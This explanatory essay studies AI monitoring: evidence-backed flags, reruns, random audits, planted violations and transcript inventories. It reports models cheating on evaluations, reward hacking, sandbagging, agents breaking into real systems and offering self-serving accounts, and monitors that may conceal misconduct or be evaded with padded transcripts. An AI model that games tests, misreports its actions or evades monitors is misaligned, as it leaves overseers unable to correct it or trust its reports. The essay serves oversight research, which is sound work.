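Both studies used competition problems, which have exact rules and a correct solution to compare with. A company that asks an agent to "make the website faster" has no such rules or solution. Most of the programs were also honest failed attempts, so the results may overstate how well a monitor would expose an agent that was trying to hide something.

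### Paying for the counterexample

Deng and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Arbiter, to do the task. In their first attempt, the reward depended only on the verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could earn most of the reward by calling everything faulty. It nearly stopped testing, and its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to fewer than one. Its reward rose, but its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed at 56–58%.

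The researchers then tied most of the reward to evidence. For a faulty program, the model could earn the following.

| What the model delivers | Reward |
|---|---|
| The verdict "faulty" | 0.05 |
| Code that runs and prints an input | 0.05 |
| An input the task allows | 0.10 |
| An input that breaks the program | 0.75 |
| The right type of fault | 0.05 |

The share of faulty programs for which it found a counterexample rose from 41% before training to 63% after it.

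No input can prove that a program is sound, so the model still earned the full reward for correctly calling a program sound without evidence, and could earn it by guessing. When the researchers tried a penalty for calling faulty programs sound, the model rejected too many sound ones. On the harder problems in one test set, the share of sound programs it recognised fell from 77% to 63%, while its "sound" verdicts became only slightly more reliable. The researchers left the penalty out of the final version.

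A counterexample can work even when the explanation that comes with it is wrong. Three experienced programmers reviewed 400 of Arbiter's explanations. Arbiter's counterexamples worked in 72% of the cases where the explanation was correct, but also in 10% of the cases where the explanation was wrong or empty. A company that rewards working tests will therefore get better explanations overall, but a reviewer should still treat the explanation as a separate claim.

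### What a rerun can't show

Some events can't be repeated. If an agent attacks another company's server, nobody should repeat the attack to prove that it happened, and the server will probably have changed. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could count the stored messages again, but they could not repeat the events of July. A company can save copies of its own systems and restart the agent from one of them, but the agent may act differently the second time, so good behaviour in the rerun would not show that it behaved well in the first run.

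A test can also be wrong. The tests that programming competitions use to judge entries contain errors, and *CodeHacker* (2026) presents a system that corrects such errors and adds harder tests. Other tests demonstrate real behaviour that isn't a fault. In a case quoted by mjtsai, curl's maintainers rejected three of five reported findings because the documentation already described those shortcomings.

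Failing to find an input that breaks a program also does not prove that the program is sound. Sinha and colleagues removed 21 programs from their collection because they had been deliberately written to fail only when one unlikely number appeared in the input. If an agent hid sabotage this way, its program would pass almost any set of randomly chosen tests.

Testing the finished work can't detect misconduct that leaves no trace in it. If an agent steals the correct answer to a task and submits it, that answer will pass every rerun. The reviewer also needs the transcript, which shows how the agent got the answer.

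### Eleven hours or 270

Verdicts of this kind mattered a great deal in June 2026, when METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

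METR detected more cheating by one model than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. It also used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. The estimate depended on how METR treated such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
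| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The first figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer. The last would mean it could do almost seven weeks of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the figures robust.

The accuracy of the usual method depends on how well METR detects cheating. Each cheating attempt that METR misses counts as a success and raises the estimate, and each honest success that it mistakes for cheating lowers it. Rerunning the finished programs would not catch all of these errors, because METR defines cheating partly by whether the model used a forbidden strategy.

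A reviewer could check a flag by repeating the model's commands in a copy of the task to see whether they reveal the answer. METR could also close the loophole and run the model again, so that the result no longer depended on a verdict about the first attempt. Rerunning the model would take more computing time, and it might find another loophole. Whether a strategy counts as forbidden also depends on the instructions, and METR thinks their exact wording can influence how often a model cheats.

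METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

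## Does demanding evidence make monitors and their readers more accurate?

Quotations and reruns let a reviewer check a flag. Requiring evidence might also make the flags more accurate, since a monitor that has to quote the offending line may read more carefully. In the most direct test so far, the requirement mainly made monitors flag more responses, both rightly and wrongly.

### A verdict with and without quotations

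Yang and colleagues compared their two prompts, one asking for a bare verdict and one for a structured report with quotations, on AutoMonitor-Bench. The benchmark contains 1,505 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, but only one contains misbehavior. The researchers tested 22 models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open-source.

| Type of misbehaviour | Responses | Where the misbehaving ones came from |
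|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 1,172 | Harmful answers from an existing collection, and insecure versions of programs |
| Sycophancy and bias | 962 | Models that had answered correctly, then switched to a wrong answer after a hint such as "I am certain that the answer is D" |
| Specification gaming (appearing to succeed while defeating the purpose of the task) | 876 | Prompts that offered a loophole, for instance by saying that the system trusts the model's own word on whether tests passed |

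The researchers measured each monitor's miss rate, the share of misbehaving responses it failed to flag, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless responses it flagged. Monitors with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates (correlation −0.54).

Across the 22 models, asking for quotations noticeably reduced the number of missed safety violations but sharply increased false alarms. It did little to help the monitors detect sycophancy. Yang and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is often spread across a response, so there is no single passage to quote. They give exact overall figures for four monitors.

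| Monitor | Misses, bare verdict | Misses, with quotations | False alarms, bare verdict | False alarms, with quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

All four monitors missed fewer harmful responses when they had to quote, but three also raised more false alarms. Half of the responses are harmless, so the two error rates count equally towards accuracy. Accuracy fell by 3.5 to 7 percentage points for those three monitors and rose by 6.5 points for Qwen3-14B.

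The general pattern does not hold for every monitor. GPT-4o-mini's miss rate on safety violations barely fell, from 49% to 46%. Its miss rate on sycophancy fell from 29% to 11%, but its false alarm rate there rose from 25% to 55%. Averaged across the four monitors, the miss rate fell most on specification gaming, from 22% to 9%.

False alarms matter more in practice than in the benchmark, because most real transcripts are harmless. Suppose a company ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which contained misbehaviour, and its error rates were the same as in the benchmark. The monitor would catch 85 cases and wrongly flag 3,564 transcripts if it gave only a verdict, compared with 93 caught and 5,742 wrongly flagged if it also gave quotations. The company would probably see fewer false alarms than this, because many of the benchmark's harmless responses answer requests that the researchers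 wrote to provoke misbehaviour.

The extra false alarms could still be worth accepting if quotations make flags much quicker to check. Yang and colleagues did not measure how long checking takes, but suppose a reviewer needed ten minutes for a bare flag and one minute for a flag with a quotation. He would spend about 608 hours on the bare flags and 97 hours on those with quotations.

### Two prompts that differ in several ways

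The comparison can't show how much of the change comes from the quotations, because the longer prompt also requires a category, a description and a severity for each finding. It defines its target broadly, as "any misbehavior or misbehavior-driven features" that could reduce safety or reliability. A monitor that would answer "false" about a small lapse may report it if it can rate the lapse "minor". But the prompt also includes an instruction to be conservative and report nothing if the evidence is insufficient, which should reduce false alarms. A cleaner experiment would compare two prompts that differ only in whether they request a quotation.

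Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt that gave labelled examples but didn't ask for quotations. With it, GPT-4o-mini's miss rate fell to 18% and its false alarm rate rose to 48%, much as they had with the evidence prompt. Qwen3-14B missed as much as before but raised fewer false alarms. The researchers conclude that changing the prompt mostly trades one kind of error for the other.

The order of the output may matter too. The evidence prompt's format puts the verdict before the quotations. Language models write their output from start to finish, so a monitor that doesn't reason first will write "true" and then select quotations to support it. A company could reverse the order so that the monitor collects quotations before giving a verdict.

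The largest gap is that Yang and colleagues scored only the verdicts and, as they state, did not study whether monitors locate the misbehaviour. A monitor that correctly answered "true" therefore got full credit even if it quoted a harmless line or invented the quotation. Monitors had to offer evidence, but the experiment did not test the effect of verifying it, because nobody discarded flags whose quotations failed a check, which is the step that makes the evidence hard.

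Training a monitor on known cases of misbehaviour improved it only on similar cases. The small model Qwen3-4B missed 59% of safety violations in code before the researchers trained it on such violations. Afterwards it missed none, with a false alarm rate of 3%, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Even when they trained it on all their data, 153,581 examples, it missed 70% of the specification gaming it had not seen before, while the untrained model missed 49%.

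### Finding the right step

A quotation saves the reviewer time only if it comes from the right place. Several benchmarks measure how well models find the point where an agent's work went wrong, but they mostly cover honest mistakes rather than misconduct.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. They called this dataset Who&When. They looked for the "decisive error" in each run, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. If τ is the original run, τ′ is the run with that step corrected, and Z is 1 for failure and 0 for success, then a decisive error satisfies

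Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels before they discussed them. The best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task. Its 148 records contain 841 errors, and annotators recorded the category, location and severity of each, with a quotation, much as in a structured flag. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on a joint measure, which *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines as the share of reported errors that match a labelled error in both location and category.

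Scores have since improved, but less than the models' progress might suggest. In *FALAT* (2026), the strongest single model, Claude Sonnet 4, found the exact step in 38.8% of the Who&When runs from agent teams assembled by an algorithm, and in only 18.9% of the longer runs from a hand-built system. The paper's own method, which searches back through the steps each action depended on, reached 46.0% and 29.1%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that larger models did not consistently do better on the same benchmark.

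In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models as judges on 1,423 runs in which agents repaired software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. Human annotators had marked the first mistake in each failed run. The table shows the results for four of the judges on the software runs, about half of which had failed. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall given in the paper.

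| Judge | Exact step found | Found within three steps | Failed runs missed | Correct runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 46% | 29% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 49% | 18% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 31% | 38% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 17% | 68% | 17% |

Opus found few of the mistakes mainly because it flagged few of the runs. But even when these judges correctly flagged a failed run, they named the right step only 19% to 38% of the time. If they had attached a quotation from the step they named, most of their correct flags would have pointed to the wrong step. A reviewer who looked only at the quotation might then dismiss a real problem.

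The exact mistake is harder to find in long records. On scientific runs, which averaged 10 steps, GPT-5.5 found it 63% of the time. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) suggests a reason. Failed runs in its sample contained 7.6 mistakes on average, only one of which was critical, and longer runs contained more. The agents later repaired 62% of the other mistakes. A judge must therefore choose among several real errors, most of which did not matter. Length may matter less in short records, where *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found no clear trend.

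These scores probably understate how well a monitor could quote evidence of misconduct. To justify a flag, the monitor needs only one line that shows a violation, and that line need not contain the earliest or most important mistake. A command that deletes a test is easier to recognise than a mistaken assumption that ruined a run fifty steps later. If the software shows the reviewer three messages on either side of the quotation, quoting a message close to the right one may be enough. The preprint by Rahman and colleagues still has placeholders for some results, so its figures may change.

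Monitors that work during a run seem to do worse than those that read the finished record. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested monitors on written reasoning. The monitors found the exact error 26% of the time when they saw the whole text and 20% when they judged it step by step. People may still be better at monitoring during a run. *HelpMeOut* (2026) tested whether monitors could raise an alarm at the right moment as someone carried out a household task. The human reference did so in 73% of the episodes with errors and raised false alarms in 17% of those without. The larger models, with reasoning enabled, did so in 42–50% and raised false alarms in 30–77%.

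### Training a monitor to locate mistakes

Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model to find mistakes, and they report that it located them better than the much larger judges. Their reward illustrates how a developer can pay for location without encouraging false alarms. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that the model labels correct, and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Most steps are correct, so a model that calls every step correct gets R_c = 1 and R_i = 0. An average of the two would give it 0.5 for finding nothing. The researchers multiplied them instead:

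R_step = R_c × R_i.

This gives zero to a model that calls everything correct or everything incorrect. On failed runs, the step score made up 70% of the reward, and the verdict on the whole run made up the rest.

The researchers then had the trained model choose the best of several attempts by an agent at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer tasks, 90.2% of the chosen attempts succeeded, compared with 84.3% of those chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap was smaller on software repairs, where the figures were 78.0% and 75.8%. This suggests that training on human-labelled locations makes a model a better judge of whole runs, although the model was also rewarded for correct verdicts. The results show less about misconduct, because the labels marked mistakes, and an agent hiding something may leave fewer visible mistakes.

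### What human raters do with evidence

A monitor's flag may help a reviewer when it is right and mislead him when it is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, measured both effects. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers assigned separate groups of about 72 raters to see different parts of this output or none of it.

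The main results concern the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least sure. Its own verdicts were right for only 60.5% of them.

| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

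Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that significantly improved raters' accuracy overall. Search results alone had no significant effect, so the selected quotations probably made the difference. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made raters most accurate when the AI was right, but they also followed it when it was wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round, the unaided accuracy of raters from the same pool had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of 1,918 sentences. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and the full output, including the AI's confidence, reduced it. Experienced security staff might therefore gain little accuracy from a monitor's quotations. But fact-checkers can find other sources with a web search, while a reviewer looking for one command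 among hundreds of messages may still need a quotation to know where to look.

### Explanations that people can verify

The theory in Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) fits these results fairly well. They argue that an AI's explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that he can use it to verify the AI's answer, so an account of how the AI reached its answer is not enough. They developed the theory to explain conflicting results from earlier experiments, and they think most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation.

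In the earlier invoice example, a reviewer can work out from the quotation that the agent replaced a correct total with a wrong one. An explanation that the agent "wanted to avoid further work", even if true, gives the reviewer nothing to calculate or look up.

However, the DeepMind results suggest that being able to check an AI's verdicts is not enough to prevent over-reliance. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts also had the quotations, so they could have checked the verdicts as well as the other group, but they still relied on the AI too much. A verdict may lead people to check less, or to interpret the same quotation in its favour.

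This is awkward for monitors, because a flag is itself a verdict. A reviewer who receives only a quotation still knows that the monitor found it suspicious. A company could partly hide the verdict by mixing in transcript passages that the monitor had not flagged, but reviewers would then have more to read.

Two later studies support the concern about verdicts, though neither tested quotations alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed raters an AI's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, on questions where the AI was unsure. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but the 5.3-point gain where it was wrong was not significant.

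Xu and colleagues also tried dividing each question into smaller ones and giving people the ones the AI was unsure about. This helped with some research and reading tasks but not with detecting deception. They suspect that the smaller questions were about what was said in a conversation, not whether the AI was deceiving anyone. A monitor that reduces a suspicion to a list of checkable facts could similarly fail to address the suspicion itself.

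In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested similar methods on 3,957 questions, including some about deception and unsafe plans by agents, and counted the majority answer of three raters. On questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model answered wrongly by itself, raters without help were right 36.7% of the time. Raters who saw up to three suggested answers from Sonnet were right only 20.6% of the time, even though the researchers had shuffled the suggestions and hidden the model's confidence. On questions that Sonnet answered correctly, the suggestions raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points.

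The share of detailed unsafe plans that raters recognised fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. Shi and colleagues describe their comparison as observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain some of the drop. But missing an unsafe plan is especially harmful in monitoring, because the human reviewer is there to catch the monitor's mistakes.

### Debates and verified quotations

A debate between two AI systems might reduce this deference, since the reader sees a case for each answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models argued for different answers over several rounds, and the judges saw quotations that software had verified. That verification is an early example of the automatic check a company would want for quotations in flags.

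Later evidence is less encouraging. The DeepMind study included a one-round debate, in which raters saw one full output arguing that a sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was inaccurate. Raters did not follow wrong verdicts as they had when they saw only one side, but when the AI was right, they did no better than raters without help. Jain and colleagues think the raters may have ignored the debate. Raters who saw only search results and quotations were significantly more accurate. A longer exchange might have worked better. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

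### Has anyone measured the effect of verification itself?

The experiments on monitors and on raters both show that extra output can replace one kind of error with another without making the final decisions much more accurate. Monitors that have to quote evidence miss less misbehaviour but usually raise more false alarms. People who see an AI's answer do better when it is right but often worse when it is wrong. Showing people quotations without a verdict avoided this problem in the DeepMind study, but that is the only study that tested it, and it covered only fact-checking.

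Neither AutoMonitor-Bench nor any of the three studies of raters isolates the effect of verification. Yang and colleagues asked for quotations but reported no score for their accuracy. Jain and colleagues told raters that every quotation was guaranteed to come from the web page, so they had no comparison group with unverified quotations. Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues instead tested suggested answers and smaller questions.

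An experiment could isolate the effect of checking quotations with software by giving two groups of reviewers the same flags, some with altered quotations. Both groups would have the transcripts, but only one would see whether the software had matched each quotation to the record. If the reviewers without the software looked up every quotation themselves, the check would save time but not change decisions. If they trusted the quotations, it would also prevent mistakes.

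The size of that benefit depends on how often monitors misquote, which researchers could measure without recruiting reviewers. Yang and colleagues have already used their evidence prompt to get quotations from 22 models. If they kept the outputs, a simple program could check the quotations against the original responses.

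## What can be done about concealed evidence and about suspicions that cannot be proved?

Being able to check a monitor's flags doesn't help when the monitor conceals what it found, so the company has to read some of the transcripts the monitor passed. It also has to decide what to do when a monitor suspects misbehaviour that no single line or test could prove.

Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts a month, of which 100 contain misbehaviour. The monitor flags 90 of these and passes the other 10, having either overlooked or concealed the misbehaviour.

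### Rereading what the monitor passed

Auditors don't examine only the invoices that a client's bookkeeper marks as doubtful. They also draw some at random from the whole ledger, so the bookkeeper can't know which ones they will see. A company can do the same with unflagged transcripts. If it rereads a share q of them, and n contain concealed misbehaviour, its chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

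If a company reads a random 5% of its transcripts and ten transcripts contain concealed misbehaviour, the chance of finding at least one of them is 40%. This assumes that each transcript is drawn independently and that the reader always recognises misbehaviour. If the reader recognises it only half of the time, the chance falls to 22%. If all ten cases are in a kind of work that the company leaves out of the sample, the chance is zero.

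Rereading 5% of the unflagged transcripts means reading about 4,750 of them. At half an hour each, this takes about 2,370 hours, which is a lot for a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten bad transcripts the monitor passed. Rereading works much better against a monitor that conceals often. If the monitor had passed 60 bad transcripts, the same effort would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and the company could then search for similar cases.

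Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, argues that a model that attacks once would probably attack again. Its reason is that even at the rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, the model would more probably attack either never or at least twice. But most of that probability comes from the cases with no attack. A model that has a great many opportunities and averages one attack will make no attacks 37% of the time, one attack 37% of the time and more than one 26% of the time. If it attacks at all, there is therefore a 58% chance that it attacks only once. The argument works only for a model that attacks somewhat more often.

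Anthropic also spent tens of hours rereading transcripts by hand, partly to check whether Claude models acting as monitors and graders were covering for Mythos Preview. It chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores. It found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. This is better evidence against frequent concealment than against rare concealment. If reviewers read 100 random transcripts in fifty hours and found no concealment, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

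Reviewers can find misbehaviour faster if they don't choose which actions to read at random. A tool built by Zhong and colleagues shows them actions unusually common in one group of agents compared with another. On the ImpossibleBench coding tasks, a reviewer would reach the first confirmed case of cheating after about four actions, compared with 91 in random order. Across three collections, the tool reduced the reading needed by a factor of 6 to 23.

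It also exposed a previously unknown loophole in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite a program's missing code. Some agents were copying the original code from the program's history. After the maintainers removed the history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50% to 18.8%. However, the tool is unlikely to reveal misbehaviour that is equally common in every group, and only a random sample can show how much the monitor misses overall.

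### Planting known violations

A company can also mix transcripts it knows to be bad into those the monitor reviews and count how many the monitor flags. Airports test their X-ray operators similarly, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags.

Anthropic has tried this on a small scale. Its monitors flag about 1% of internal traffic. A second automated stage discards 95% of those flags as probable false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining sessions each week. Anthropic placed five known bad transcripts in a day's traffic, and the second stage passed four to the researchers. With only five cases, the true rate at which it passes on bad transcripts could be from about 28% to 99%.

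The second stage was still worth testing, because evidence can be lost there without any monitor concealing it. In two incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached the researchers, probably because the second stage focused on more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

The result also depends heavily on what the company plants. On a difficult set of 20 test transcripts, Anthropic's monitor caught 87% of the cases. That fell to 63% when the company put 200,000 tokens of harmless text before each case, and to 32% when it put another 200,000 after. The last test is less realistic, because the monitor normally runs many times during a session. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the system found a strategy that got past the monitor almost every time. So a monitor may catch every crude violation the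 company plants and still miss an agent that is trying to hide.

A monitor that recognised the planted transcripts could flag all of them and still conceal others. Old cases with the names and details changed are probably harder to recognise than invented ones. Anthropic has also tested whether its models, acting as monitors, would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of themselves. It saw nothing concerning, but acknowledges that it used few scenarios, that they were probably unrealistic, and that another Claude model did most of the grading.

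### A second reader and an inventory

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. METR's involvement helped uncover this incident before METR had read anything, because Anthropic had to work out which transcripts it had.

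Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that contained them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding those four is a useful test of the method, much like finding planted cases, but Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the search. Claude was also reviewing other Claude models and may share their blind spots. Under its agreement, METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it can look for cases that Anthropic did not select.

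In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, had asked Anthropic which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs in the original search came from. It also asked whether the three incidents were the only ones, which confirming those three would not establish.

A claim to have found everything is easier to check if the report includes an inventory of transcripts. The inventory would show how many transcripts exist for each period, model and type of work, how many the monitor read, which ones it skipped and how many flags reviewers dismissed. The total number of transcripts should come from the software that runs the agents, not from the monitor. If that software numbers every session when it starts, a missing transcript leaves a gap in the sequence.

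ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's latest assessment, gives part of such an inventory.

| Internal traffic | Share the monitors read |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning from the most common agent set-ups | All |
| Other written reasoning with signs of tool use | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
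| Everything else | 0.02% |

A reader can use these figures to judge how strongly an absence of flags suggests good behaviour. If misbehaviour occurs in ten exchanges, a random sample of 0.2% has only a 2% chance of including any of them. According to ai.rud.is, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk estimate all occurred in traffic it sampled at that rate.

An inventory would also show when nobody had checked. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one setting switched off both the blocking and the recording of flags. Anthropic could still review the transcripts it had kept. A newer Claude model flagged 62 of them, not counting deliberate tests, and the company found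 no concerning misuse.

Without a transcript, even a late review is impossible. ai.rud.is describes another case, in which an agent deleted a large number of computing jobs while working for an employee whose sessions the company did not log. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

### Misbehaviour without a decisive line

Some misbehaviour leaves no evidence that a report could quote. An agent that deliberately does poor work on safety research may make only mistakes that an honest agent could also make. Anthropic believes that its monitors detect most kinds of misalignment in coding agents, but it excludes this strategic underperformance from that claim. It also warns that its investigations may miss subtler misbehaviour when there is no unambiguous evidence. A company that ignored every suspicion it couldn't prove would probably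 never find an agent that was underperforming on purpose.

Sometimes the evidence appears only when someone compares many transcripts. Suppose an agent makes errors in 36 of 300 tasks for a company's safety team, but in 12 of 300 for other teams. No single error proves anything, but a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. The safety team's tasks may be harder, which the company could test by giving the agent the same tasks under another team's name.

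Misuse by customers raises a similar problem, because a hacking campaign may consist of requests that each look harmless. According to ai.rud.is, this is one reason Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days.

A company can also test some suspicions about what a model believed. In one of the incidents from July, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while writing repeatedly that the internet it saw was simulated. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation, but later reran the model from several points in the transcript with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real changed the model's behaviour little, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof.

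Anthropic now thinks that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and says that the company should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account. The reruns can't prove what the model believed the first time, but they are better evidence than that account. They also cast doubt on a more favourable transcript, in which an internal research model called off its attack when it realised that the target was real. The model continued the attack in most of the reruns.

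### What 5,085 flags cost to review

The monitor in the example correctly flags 90 transcripts a month. If it also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 4,995, reviewers receive 5,085 flags, of which only 1.8% are correct.

If a reviewer needs 30 minutes to investigate a bare score, reviewing every flag would take about 2,540 hours, the work of 16 full-time reviewers. If each flag quotes the relevant lines and takes two minutes to check, the total falls to about 170 hours, the work of one reviewer. Both times are assumptions, and two minutes may not be enough when the meaning of a line depends on the rest of the session. The assumed false alarm rate of 5% is also optimistic compared with the results on AutoMonitor-Bench, where requiring quotations usually raised the rate.

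A second filter could reduce the work further. If it discarded 95% of the flags, as Anthropic's does, 254 would remain. If it also kept four out of five real cases, as in Anthropic's small trial, 72 of those 254 (28%) would be right. But it would also discard 18 real cases that the monitor had found.

### Scores for attention, evidence for consequences

A company can use soft evidence safely by letting suspicion scores decide which transcripts people read, but requiring hard evidence for serious consequences, such as withdrawing a model or publicly accusing its developer. An invented score then wastes a reviewer's time but isn't enough on its own to condemn an agent. The company still benefits from correct suspicions that the monitor can't prove.

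A company can reasonably take temporary measures before it has proof. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a month in the spring when the company froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as loopholes and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after fixing them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing new kinds of failure. It restored limited access after adding monitoring that covered whole sessions.

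Anthropic says that even ambiguous evidence might lead it to change how it trains its models. But retraining may be a less mild response than it seems, because an agent trained to avoid a monitor's suspicion may only learn to look less suspicious. When Anthropic added a new classifier to its riskier training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

Urgent harm is the main exception to waiting for hard evidence. If an agent is about to attack another company's server, a reviewer who checks the quotation the next morning is too late. Anthropic now uses a classifier in its internal hacking tests that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Let p be the chance that such an alarm is right, H the harm that blocking prevents and C the cost of stopping a harmless task. Blocking is worthwhile if

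pH > (1 − p)C.

If only 1.8% of alarms are right, H must be more than about 55 times C. An attack on a hospital's computers would easily meet that condition, but a suspicious edit that a programmer could undo in a minute probably would not.

Another objection is that scores also determine which transcripts people never see. If reviewers read only the transcripts with high scores, a low score conceals misbehaviour as effectively as silence. This can happen without any favouritism. Anthropic found that its newer monitors of written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. High scores can also mislead reviewers, as wrong AI verdicts misled the raters in the Google DeepMind study. The company should therefore have reviewers read some transcripts chosen at random, and hide the scores until the reviewers have decided.

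### Testing scores in bulk

A company can test whether the monitor's scores are accurate on average, even though it can't check any single score. It groups the transcripts by score, draws a random sample from each group and has people judge the sampled transcripts without seeing the scores. Suppose the monitor in the example flags every transcript that scores 50 or more, and the true figures are as follows.

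| Score | Transcripts | With misbehaviour | Share | Hours to read all, at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 100 |
| 50 to 89 | 4,885 | 30 | 0.6% | 2,443 |
| Below 50 | 94,915 | 10 | 0.01% | 47,458 |

A transcript that scores above 90 here has a 30% chance of containing misbehaviour, not 90%. The score is still very useful, because reviewers who start with the 200 transcripts above 90 will find 60 of the 100 bad ones in the first 100 hours.

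The lowest group is much harder to test. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts from it would contain a bad one only about 10% of the time, so the company would need planted cases to learn how the monitor treats misbehaviour it tends to score low.

These tests also go out of date when the agents or the monitor change. Anthropic regularly updates its second-stage filters without measuring how many real cases the new versions discard.

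### Rules and discretion

Tirole's theory gives one reason why organisations replace a supervisor's discretion with rules. Discretion lets the supervisor use what he knows, but if he colludes with the agent, he uses it for their joint benefit. For instance, a foreman who can recommend anyone for promotion can trade recommendations for favours. Promoting by seniority prevents this, but the company can no longer use his knowledge of who works well. That loss is small if he would have distorted the information anyway.

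Requiring hard evidence for serious consequences is a rule of this kind, because it prevents the monitor's opinion from deciding the outcome. The company can allow more discretion over which transcripts to read, since it keeps the unread ones and can check them later.

The people who review flags also have discretion. When 98% of flags are false, dismissing one is nearly always right, so reviewers may get into the habit of dismissing them without much thought. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some of its monitors' flags on training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

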